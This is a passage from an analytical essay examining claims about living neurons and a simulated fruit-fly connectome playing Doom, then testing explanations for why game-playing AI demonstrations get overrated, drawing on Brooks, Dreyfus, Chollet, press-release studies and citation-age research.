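The opposite claim, that the software had taken over, also rests on weak evidence. Buntz had reported in February that Cole's decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it begins to determine the actions regardless of the neurons' activity, and described Cole's work as a constant fight against this. But Buntz left out two qualifications. Cole wrote those words about an optional, larger decoder with an extra layer of 32 units, which was not the one in the video. He also said the cause might be the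 random spikes produced by Cortical Labs' simulator, a program that stands in for the CL1 when no living cells are available.

Buntz's worry was still reasonable. Cole also noted that the decoder had learned much less in testing when the constant term was removed, that real hardware might behave differently, and that this "should definitely be tested with ablations". His settings therefore came at least partly from work on a simulator whose spikes were unrelated to the game.

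### Six hundred runs with no neurons

A few days later Buntz tried the ablations himself. He ran Cole's code for 451 episodes on a rented graphics processor and another 150 on a MacBook. He had no neurons, so these were software-only runs. He counted an episode as a breakthrough if its reward was above −600, on a scale whose floor was −1,000. On the graphics processor, the results were these:

| Input to the decoder | Episodes above −600 | Best reward |
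|---|---|---|
| "Intact" signal | 27% | −100 |
| Random numbers | 7% | −330 |
| Zeros | 8% | −380 |

The agent never killed anything in any of them. Buntz concluded that the structured signal mattered and that the system was not just software passed off as living tissue. But he added that only a test with real cells could show whether neurons did the learning.

There was probably no structured signal. According to Cortical Labs' *Simulator-Only Components*, the simulator generates random synthetic spikes unless the user supplies a recording or a custom source, and Cole's notes also describe its spikes as random. Buntz did not mention changing this default. If he kept it, his "intact" signal was also noise, so he was comparing two kinds of noise.

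Differences between the two inputs may help explain the gap between 27 and 7 per cent. The replacement noise always lies between 0 and 1, according to code reproduced by Mintlify, a host for software documentation. Spike counts are whole numbers and can be larger, so the decoder may behave differently with each input. Chance may also have contributed, because there were only 15 starting points, each supplying ten related episodes, and some improved quickly while others never did.

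Buntz's runs used no neurons, yet they produced better results with the normal signal than with zeros or noise, the same pattern Cole had offered as evidence for the neurons. Buntz did not make this point, but a similar gap on the real device would therefore be weak evidence that living cells had learned.

The Mintlify documentation contains a table of expected outcomes, in which reward, kills and survival time all increase with real spikes and stay flat without them. Someone looking for better data could easily mistake these for measured results, but the table comes with none. Neither Cole nor Cortical Labs seems to have published learning curves from the CL1.

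### An imitation with 132 parameters

Michael Ayles imitated the neurons' play with a network of only 132 parameters. Its inputs were the enemy's angle, distance and visibility. With this information, shooting monsters only requires turning until the angle is close to zero and then firing. A very small network can learn to do that, so clumsy success at it is little evidence of what 200,000 neurons can do.

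However, Ayles's network did not have to find the enemy in the picture, and finding it is much of the difficulty of playing from the screen. Parker and Bryant's Quake agents of 2008 needed 420 weights to find one dark figure in a bare room, and the small Doom networks of 2026 that worked from images or grids of brightness had more than a million. Ayles's result therefore does not show that 132 parameters could replace Cole's whole system.

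The imitation is more informative about how the work was divided. In Cole's system the encoder, an ordinary convolutional network, processes the image. Once it has learned to signal where the monster is, the cells and the decoder may be left with a task about as small as the one Ayles set. The neurons might therefore have needed to do little, though the imitation cannot show how much they did.

### The fly brain

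On 3 September 2026, researchers from Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published a map of the nervous system of an adult male fruit fly. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Three days later Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, announced that he was training a simulation of the fly's nervous system to play Doom.

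Such a map, called a connectome, records which neurons connect to which, and through how many contact points, or synapses. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how programmers turn one into a simulation. In the simplest approach, every neuron follows the same rule, roughly:

new voltage = λ × old voltage + c × Σ (synapses from each neuron that has just fired)

Synapses that excite the cell count as positive and those that inhibit it as negative. The factor λ, which is less than 1, makes the voltage leak away, and the neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. For example, λ and c might both be 0.5 and the threshold 7. If a cell has 12 exciting synapses and 4 inhibiting ones, all active at every step, they add 4 to its voltage each time, while half of the previous voltage leaks away. The voltage goes from 4 to 6 to 7, and the cell fires on the third step.

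Only the numbers of synapses in this example would come from the fly. The map omits each synapse's strength and delay and the cells' electrical properties, so programmers guess these values, take them from other research or adjust them until the simulation behaves sensibly. In a 2024 study that Mineault describes, Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron identical properties and used one constant for all the connections. The simulation still reproduced some simple behaviours, so the wiring alone evidently contains useful information.

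In a three-sentence description of his system, quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), Wormuth says that each frame of Doom stimulates sensory neurons and that the program maps neural activity to the game's controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells of a type called PPL101 "as reinforcement".

The connections between the simulated neurons therefore came from the map, but Wormuth had to link the game's pixels to sensory cells and neural activity to keys himself. The post does not explain how he did this or whether training changed those links. It is also unclear how the simulated fly was supposed to learn, because stimulating a dopamine cell changes later behaviour only if the simulation has a rule by which dopamine alters connections, and a wiring map contains no such rule. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* described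 a loop "rewarding survival and punishing mistakes", although Wormuth had mentioned only a response to damage.

Bentley watched the live stream for PC Gamer and reported in *After Google mapped an adult male fruit fly's brain* (2026) that the simulated fly was on round 6,385 and "not very good". Slashdot reprinted the passage in *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026). Without a score for random play, it is impossible to tell whether the fly had learned anything.

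If it does improve, the obvious check will be to repeat the training with the same neurons and the same number of connections, but joined at random. If the randomly wired brain played as well, the fly's anatomy would not explain the improvement. Neither Wormuth's announcement nor the press coverage mentions such a test.

In another demonstration from the same week, a simulated fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber quite well, but its creator acknowledged that it had trained heavily on one song and could not play others. According to Mineault, it made little use of the picture. Some projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own connections, and in those, he wrote, "the connectome is beside the point". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a working path from the senses to the muscles, and building one remains a research problem.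 He was nevertheless pleased to see the public playing with real scientific data.

### What was new, and who noticed

Learning to play Doom was not new in either case. Living neurons had not played Doom before, but DeMarse's rat neurons had learned a simulated task in 2004. The clearest advance was in the connection between cells and computer. Hogan and colleagues report that earlier systems either required slow, specialised hardware programming or, if written in Python, took more than 60 milliseconds to respond, which is over two frames of Doom. On the CL1, a Python command can start stimulation in about a tenth of a millisecond. The same code runs on the simulator, so a programmer without a laboratory can prepare an experiment.

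This fits Cortical Labs' video, in which the scientist Alon Loeffler said the company had "solved the interface problem" and invited others to develop better learning. An outsider getting Doom to work with living cells is reasonable evidence that the interface works. It is little evidence for the more ambitious claim by Hogan and colleagues that neurons need only a fraction of a per cent of the energy and practice that AI systems require. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares the Pong cultures with deep reinforcement learning, but the Doom system cannot settle whether that claim is true while a conventional program learns alongside the cells.

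Reporters differed over what deserved credit. Scientific American explained the interface and the earlier Pong work but ended by saying that neurons were playing Doom "badly, but they're learning", though the claim of learning lacked data. TechRadar reported the doubts of Reddit users, who asked whether the cells were learning or merely reacting and sometimes getting lucky. Neither mentioned that software had been playing Doom from the screen since 2016. Buntz came closest to the right distinction when he wrote that the concept was old and that the project was unusual for its transparency, with public code and built-in tests.

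Coverage of the fly was calmer, and treated the brain map as the scientific achievement and Doom as the joke that followed. Gizmodo called the map "a major milestone in neuroscience" and introduced the games with "And of course, just days later". Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* proposed a law that any sufficiently advanced technology "will immediately be forced to play Doom". However, its headline wrongly described the fly brain as running Doom, and HotHardware's described engineers teaching it to play, which nobody had shown.

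## Why such demonstrations are taken for revolutions: explanations tested on the cases

Reporters treated the fly brain's game of Doom as a joke and the neurons' game as a possible turning point, although software had played Doom long before either. Reactions to game-playing machines have been uneven since the 1950s:

| Case | What was new | What already existed | Strongest public claim | What later tests found |
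|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program, 1956–1962 | adjusting its own scoring formula | looking ahead and scoring positions | "virtually unbeatable" | lost all eight games to two title contenders |
| TD-Gammon, from 1991 | near-expert play through self-play | temporal-difference learning | beat experts "from scratch" | its best versions also used hand-made features; experts adopted its opening play |
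| Quake II agents, 2008 | aiming in a shooter from the screen image | evolving a network's weights | none in the press | later Doom researchers overlooked them |
| Deep Q-network, 2013–2015 | one method for dozens of games, from pixels | Q-learning, replay memory | "a general purpose learning agent" | the method worked widely, but each network knew one game |
| Arnold, 2016 | Doom deathmatches from pixels | deep Q-learning | "better than any human possibly can" | a competition organiser could beat every bot of 2017 |
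| OpenAI's Dota 2 systems, 2017–2019 | wins over champions through very large-scale self-play | self-play, actor-critic learning | "vastly more complex" than chess and Go | beat nearly all public teams, with 17 of 117 heroes |
| GPT-4 in Doom, 2024 | a general model with no practice at the game | trained Doom agents | "can play Doom" | never finished the first level; later models finished other long games |
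| Neurons in Doom, 2026 | living cells between the picture and the controls | Doom agents, neurons in control loops | "a genuine inflection point" | no published test separates the cells' learning from the software's |

No single explanation covers every case. Some explanations concern how people judge machines, and others concern how research reaches the public.

### Judging a machine as if it were a person

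Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, gave a simple explanation in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017): people mistake performance for competence. When they see someone do one thing well, they estimate what else that person can do. A stranger who gives clear directions probably also knows how to pay on the bus. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park presumably knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies, and that nobody can eat one. A program that labels photographs may know none of this, but people make the same assumptions about it.

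The alarm about Arnold follows this pattern closely. A person who could hunt opponents through an unfamiliar building on a screen could also find their way through a real one, and Salon assumed the same of the bot.

Language makes the mistake easier. Brooks calls "learning" a "suitcase word", a term he borrows from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for a word with many meanings. Learning to use chopsticks, for example, is very unlike learning a tune. Researchers and their press offices announce one instance of learning, and the headline drops the qualification. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call such a part "G0034" and see whether they could still convince themselves that it understood anything.

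McDermott's test works well on the claim that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience". Without that word, the Pong experiment showed that cultures hit the ball slightly more often after some practice. The test also works on Arnold. Replacing "learned to duck" with "held down the crouch key because its programmers had written that instruction" removes most of Inverse's story.

Brooks's explanation does not fit the neurons that played Doom, however. They played like beginners, so nobody could have inferred broad ability from a skilful performance. People were excited because the player was made of neurons.

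### First steps and bought skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, used the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress towards true AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell found talk of first steps in descriptions of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

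The makers of game-playing agents have also talked this way. After OpenAI's bot won at a reduced, one-on-one version of Dota 2, Greg Brockman described it as a step towards systems that could learn a job like surgery.

But some first steps do lead to further progress. Samuel's delta reappeared as the temporal-difference error in TD-Gammon and the deep Q-network, and self-play, used early on for checkers, was later used for Dota 2. Anyone who predicted in 1992 that TD-Gammon's approach would spread to other games was right, though it took about twenty years. GPT-3 has also turned out to be a poor example of the fallacy. It was plausibly a step towards more general systems, since a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, has finished Portal and won NetHack. Dreyfus's argument shows that early success does not guarantee further progress, but it offers no way to predict which successes will lead to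 more.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that winning a game reveals little about this efficiency, because developers can produce skill at a known task without it, by building in their own knowledge or adding training data. He imagines a program with a table that pairs each stored situation with a suitable action. Faced with a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and repeats its action. With enough entries, it could master any video game but would be useless at anything else.

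The number of entries grows quickly. To cover every combination of d features with k possible values each, the table needs

kᵈ entries

RETALIATE's table for Unreal Tournament covered only 3³, or 27, situations. Most of its skill came from its designers, who had used their own knowledge to simplify the game. A table for ten features with ten values each would need ten billion entries, and filling it would take an enormous amount of practice. OpenAI Five had 45,000 years of practice. No person can practise for that long, so great skill in a human player is good evidence of an ability to learn. Spectators who apply the same rule to a machine don't see how much practice produced its score.

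Chollet calls OpenAI Five "very brittle" because players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. That is too strong, since it lost only 42 of 7,257 public games, though a few teams did find weaknesses. TD-Gammon is a harder case for his argument. Its skill came from a great deal of practice at one game, as he would expect, but that practice also produced a discovery. Its preferred opening contradicted what experts believed, so its designer could not have built that knowledge in.

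### Staging and distance

The people who arrange a demonstration decide what the audience sees. In *Demo or Die*, Wagner and Capucciati (1996) described a demonstration of a software technology called NEO that they had designed for the company SunSoft. They openly called it primarily a marketing tool, used the phrase "marketing theatre" in their subtitle, and attributed the demonstration's success to its visual design and story. Sociologists have also compared technology demonstrations with theatre, because the presenter acts out a future in which people already use the system. The audience therefore has to judge the invention together with a fictional account of its use.

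Exaggeration evidently does not require a staged show. OpenAI's bot played Dendi, a famous opponent, on a stage and in a format too short for him to find its weaknesses, though the company soon published the tactics that beat it. The 2016 Doom competition had neutral organisers, public rules and no human players, yet the press made bolder claims about Arnold than about the Dota bot.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on staging. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he argues that "distance lends enchantment". The further people are from the scientific work, the more decisively perfect, or wrong, it looks. Scientists know that experiments depend on skills that are hard to put into words, and when a replication fails, they can argue indefinitely about whether anyone did the experiment properly. Outsiders see the result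 without the argument, so they can be more certain than the scientists. Distance in time has the same effect, and historians who re-examine classic experiments rarely find them as simple as they now look.

Samuel's reputation grew in this way, long after his own modest reports. Even critics of hype have repeated the exaggeration. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks warns that people's estimates of AI are usually "wildly overinflated", but he also writes that Samuel's program came to play at an expert human level, when in fact it had lost every game against the best players.

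TD-Gammon reversed the pattern. Its greatest admirers were expert players who had studied its moves, while the general press hardly discussed it. People who don't know a system closely can apparently be indifferent to it as well as enchanted by it.

### Promises, money and press releases

Sociologists who study expectations in science see promises as a way to attract money and allies, who then have their own reasons to repeat them. Mitchell describes a cycle of this kind in AI. In 1958, after the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple forerunner of today's neural networks, the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". Leading researchers went on to make similar predictions, and governments and companies funded the work until progress stalled. McDermott warned in 1984 that funding for the whole field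 might vanish within five years if self-driving vehicles failed, and about five years later it did fall sharply. When Mitchell received her doctorate in 1990, she was told to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

Cortical Labs fits this account well. It sells the device that housed the neurons, and it used its video to invite outsiders to improve the system's learning, so it needs customers and collaborators more than a high score. Google's purchase of DeepMind soon after the first Atari paper also fits, though the timing alone does not show that Google bought the company because of the paper.

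A promise can also do harm when it only seems to have been fulfilled, as when Schaeffer sought funding for checkers research that Samuel's work had supposedly made unnecessary. Some demonstrators promise very little. De Wynter, for example, compared GPT-4 unfavourably with his grandmother, which was unlikely to attract investors.

Some of the exaggeration that reporters are often blamed for begins before a story reaches them. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by twenty leading British universities in 2011, with the original research papers and with 668 news stories. The study looked for exaggeration in advice to readers, claims about causes, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals or cells. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019),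 who repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015, report that the original study found exaggerations in the news to be strongly associated with similar exaggerations in the press releases.

The problem seems avoidable. In the first study, exaggerated releases did not seem to attract more coverage, so universities may gain little from them. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) points out that scientists approve these releases, so they can correct the wording. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that overstated claims about causes later became less common.

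All of this evidence concerns health research, and an association cannot prove that the press releases caused the errors in the news. The coverage of Arnold is more direct evidence, because news outlets repeated Carnegie Mellon's claim that it beat humans. Coverage can also repeat modest claims, as it did with de Wynter's. But journalists themselves added the most extreme claims about Arnold.

### Stronger language in the research papers

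Research papers have also become more promotional. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) counted sensational words, such as those stressing novelty, importance, scale or quality, in the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, while abstracts in other fields on the same preprint server changed much more slowly. The gap widened faster after 2022. Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect AI writing assistants, but their only evidence is the timing.

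Counting words cannot show whether a claim is a boast or an accurate description. Lample and Chaplot and DeepMind both claimed to be first, and the two claims would count the same, although DeepMind's was much better supported.

The trend extends beyond AI, and deep learning cannot have started it, because it was under way in biomedical research decades earlier. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites an earlier study of about 2.4 million abstracts from biomedical research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in which the use of 139 promotional adjectives grew significantly between 1985 and 2020.

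Critics of AI exaggerate too. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) discusses "criti-hype", criticism that concentrates on the dangers of systems that work too well and overlooks how often real systems fail at basic tasks. Salon's warning about Arnold's growing appetite for death closely fits this description, as some of the actual bots were firing rockets at walls.

### Forgotten predecessors

Researchers can also overstate the novelty of their work because they do not know what came before. The age of the work they cite is a rough measure of this. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) calculates the average age of the works each paper cites, counting back from the year of the citing paper. A 2020 paper that cites one work from 2010 and one from 2000 scores 15 years.

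Wahle and colleagues sampled a database of about 240 million papers and covered the years 1980 to 2023. These were some of the averages:

| Field | Mean age of cited work, in years |
|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 9.44 |
| Machine learning | 9.63 |
| Computer science as a whole | 10.14 |
| Mathematics | 11.52 |
| History | 14.90 |

*Citation Amnesia* also found declines of 12.8 per cent in language processing and 5.5 per cent in machine learning from earlier peaks. The abstract describes these as falls in citation age, while the main text applies the same figures to the share of citations to work more than ten years old.

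Other studies have found similar patterns. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined about 71,500 papers on language processing. About 62 per cent of the works they cited were from the previous five years, and only 17 per cent were more than ten years old. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compared papers on reward models, which learn to score the output of other models, with papers on evaluation metrics, a closely related subject. In 2025 the works cited were on average 3.6 years old in the reward-model papers and 5.0 years old in the metrics papers.

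Industry funding seems to make little difference to the age of the work a paper cites. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found that cited work had a mean age of 4.79 years in industry-funded papers at ten leading conferences and 5.03 years in papers without funding. The difference is about three months, though the paper's full title describes it as a "larger recency bias".

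Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, doubt that these figures show forgetfulness. They studied roughly 300,000 preprints from 2013 to 2022. The average age of cited work fell from more than 12 years to less than 7 in the AI fields but rose from 14.9 to 17.2 in a branch of mathematics. Over the same period, annual submissions in language processing rose from 219 to 7,133. Nguyen and Eger think a field growing so quickly will naturally cite newer work.

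A simple model supports them. Suppose that authors choose references at random from everything their field has ever published, and that its output grows by a constant fraction r each year. Then

mean age of cited work = 1/r

The mean age is ten years when growth is 10 per cent a year and five years when it is 20 per cent, so faster growth alone can halve the age without any change in how authors read.

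Wahle and colleagues tried to allow for growth by dividing the mean citation age by log(V + 1), where V is the number of papers in the field that year. This correction works in the wrong direction. If V rises from 1,000 to 10,000 while the mean age stays at ten years, the adjusted figure falls by a quarter, even though nobody's citing habits have changed. They offer better evidence from the history of computer science, where citation age rose along with the number of papers between 2000 and 2010, then fell over the next decade while the number kept rising, so growth cannot be the only influence.

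Even a perfect measure of citation age would not show whether researchers had missed important papers. Wahle and colleagues acknowledge that this takes expert judgement, case by case. Parker and Bryant's first Quake II paper was eight years old when the Doom researchers overlooked it in 2016. According to Nguyen and Eger's figures, the average work cited in machine learning that year was 8.8 years old, so the Quake paper was not unusually old. The Doom researchers more likely missed it because Parker and Bryant trained their agents mainly by artificial evolution and belonged to a different research community. The 2017 Doom paper that did credit them also used evolution.

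Ignorance of earlier work was not a factor everywhere, since de Wynter and the makers of GameNGen both acknowledged their predecessors.

### The opposite error

Sceptics can make the reverse mistake and dismiss a real advance. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "a chorus of critics" replied that it was not thinking. This is now called the AI effect, in which a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chollet quotes her alongside a similar remark that people lose respect for a feat when they know how the machine performs it.

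Chollet thinks McCorduck was wrong to complain. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program may have no such ability. The intelligence belonged to the engineers, and the program is only its product, much as a written proof is the product of a mathematician's thinking. On this view, the critics are pointing out that the task never measured what people thought it did, rather than changing the standard.

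The history of chess supports each side in part. In 1973 Allen Newell listed the abilities that people use in chess, including planning, perception and several kinds of learning, and many researchers assumed that a winning program would need them. Deep Blue won in 1997 without most of them. Researchers then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence. That was a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but it also changed the standard after the result was known, and anyone who dislikes a result can do the same.

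A critic can avoid this suspicion by stating in advance what would count. Chollet did so in 2019 when he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that tests how well a system handles tasks that neither it nor its developers have prepared for. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in that series, is therefore better evidence of flexibility than any victory at Dota 2. The score is convincing to the extent that the puzzles were new to the model.

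Flat statements about what machines cannot do have aged badly. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) mocks Dreyfus for arguing that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was an opponent, so his summary may be unfair, but robots have since played the game. Brooks has said that large language models "cannot reason at all", which is hard to reconcile with a model that wrote its own software for playing NetHack and then won. Brooks means that the models do not do what people do when they reason, and that may be true. But "reason" is as much a suitcase word as "learn", and his statement will mislead anyone who takes it as a forecast of what the models can achieve.

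People can also underrate a system by considering only whether its parts are new. The main parts of the deep Q-network all existed beforehand, and by that standard almost nothing in the table was new. A better test is whether anyone had already used the same parts to do the same job, and nobody had before the deep Q-network or OpenAI Five. People who ask what was new in a demonstration to guard against hype can overlook a new combination or a new scale.

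Some advances also look too easy to admire. Mitchell cites Minsky's remark that "easy things are hard" for machines, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation that sight and movement evolved over such a long time that people use them without effort and do not notice their complexity. Parker and Bryant's agents found a dark figure in a bare room, which a small child could do. An audience would have been far more impressed by a bot with perfect aim, even one that read the target's coordinates from the game's memory. The deep Q-network also relied on what it saw, but it was admired, perhaps because its results were scores that anyone could compare.

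The AI effect is not universal either, since specialists went on admiring the deep Q-network after they knew how it worked.

Brooks links both errors with a saying by Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future: people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's example in MIT Technology Review is satellite navigation. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978, nearly cancelled the programme several times and first used it in combat in 1991. It now helps synchronise the electricity grid. TD-Gammon fits only the second half of the saying, since the public hardly noticed it in the short run. The saying is also difficult to refute because the short run has no defined end, and Brooks asks how long the long term is.

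### The selection problem

Most of these cases are on record because they became famous, which makes them a poor guide to demonstrations in general. Let p be the share of all demonstrations that people overrate, a the chance that an overrated one becomes famous, and b the chance that any other does. Then

share of famous demonstrations that are overrated = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose, using invented figures, that people overrate only 5 per cent of demonstrations, but that 40 per cent of those become famous, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Overrated demonstrations would then make up 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.019), or 51 per cent, of the famous ones. A historian who studied only famous cases would conclude that people overrate about half of all demonstrations, about ten times the true figure. The bias is probably strong in practice, because exaggerated coverage helps make a demonstration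 famous.

Underrated work has the opposite problem, since a forgotten system cannot appear in any table. The Quake II agents are known today because a few later researchers cited them, but nobody knows how many similar projects left no trace.

The selection of cases also weakens support for the explanations, because with so many cases and theories, almost any theory will match some case. Mismatches are more informative, since one clear exception refutes a claim that distance from the research always makes people more impressed by it, or that exaggeration always begins with a press release. Neither matches nor mismatches can establish how often each cause operates.

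To estimate that, researchers would have to choose their sample before knowing how the public reacted. Sumner and colleagues came closer by selecting press releases by university and year, although a release exists only if somebody thought the research worth publicising. The nine bots that entered the known-map track of the 2016 Doom competition are such a sample, though a very small one. Reporters said that Arnold, which came second, was better than people, but they do not seem to have said so of any of the other eight, including the winner.
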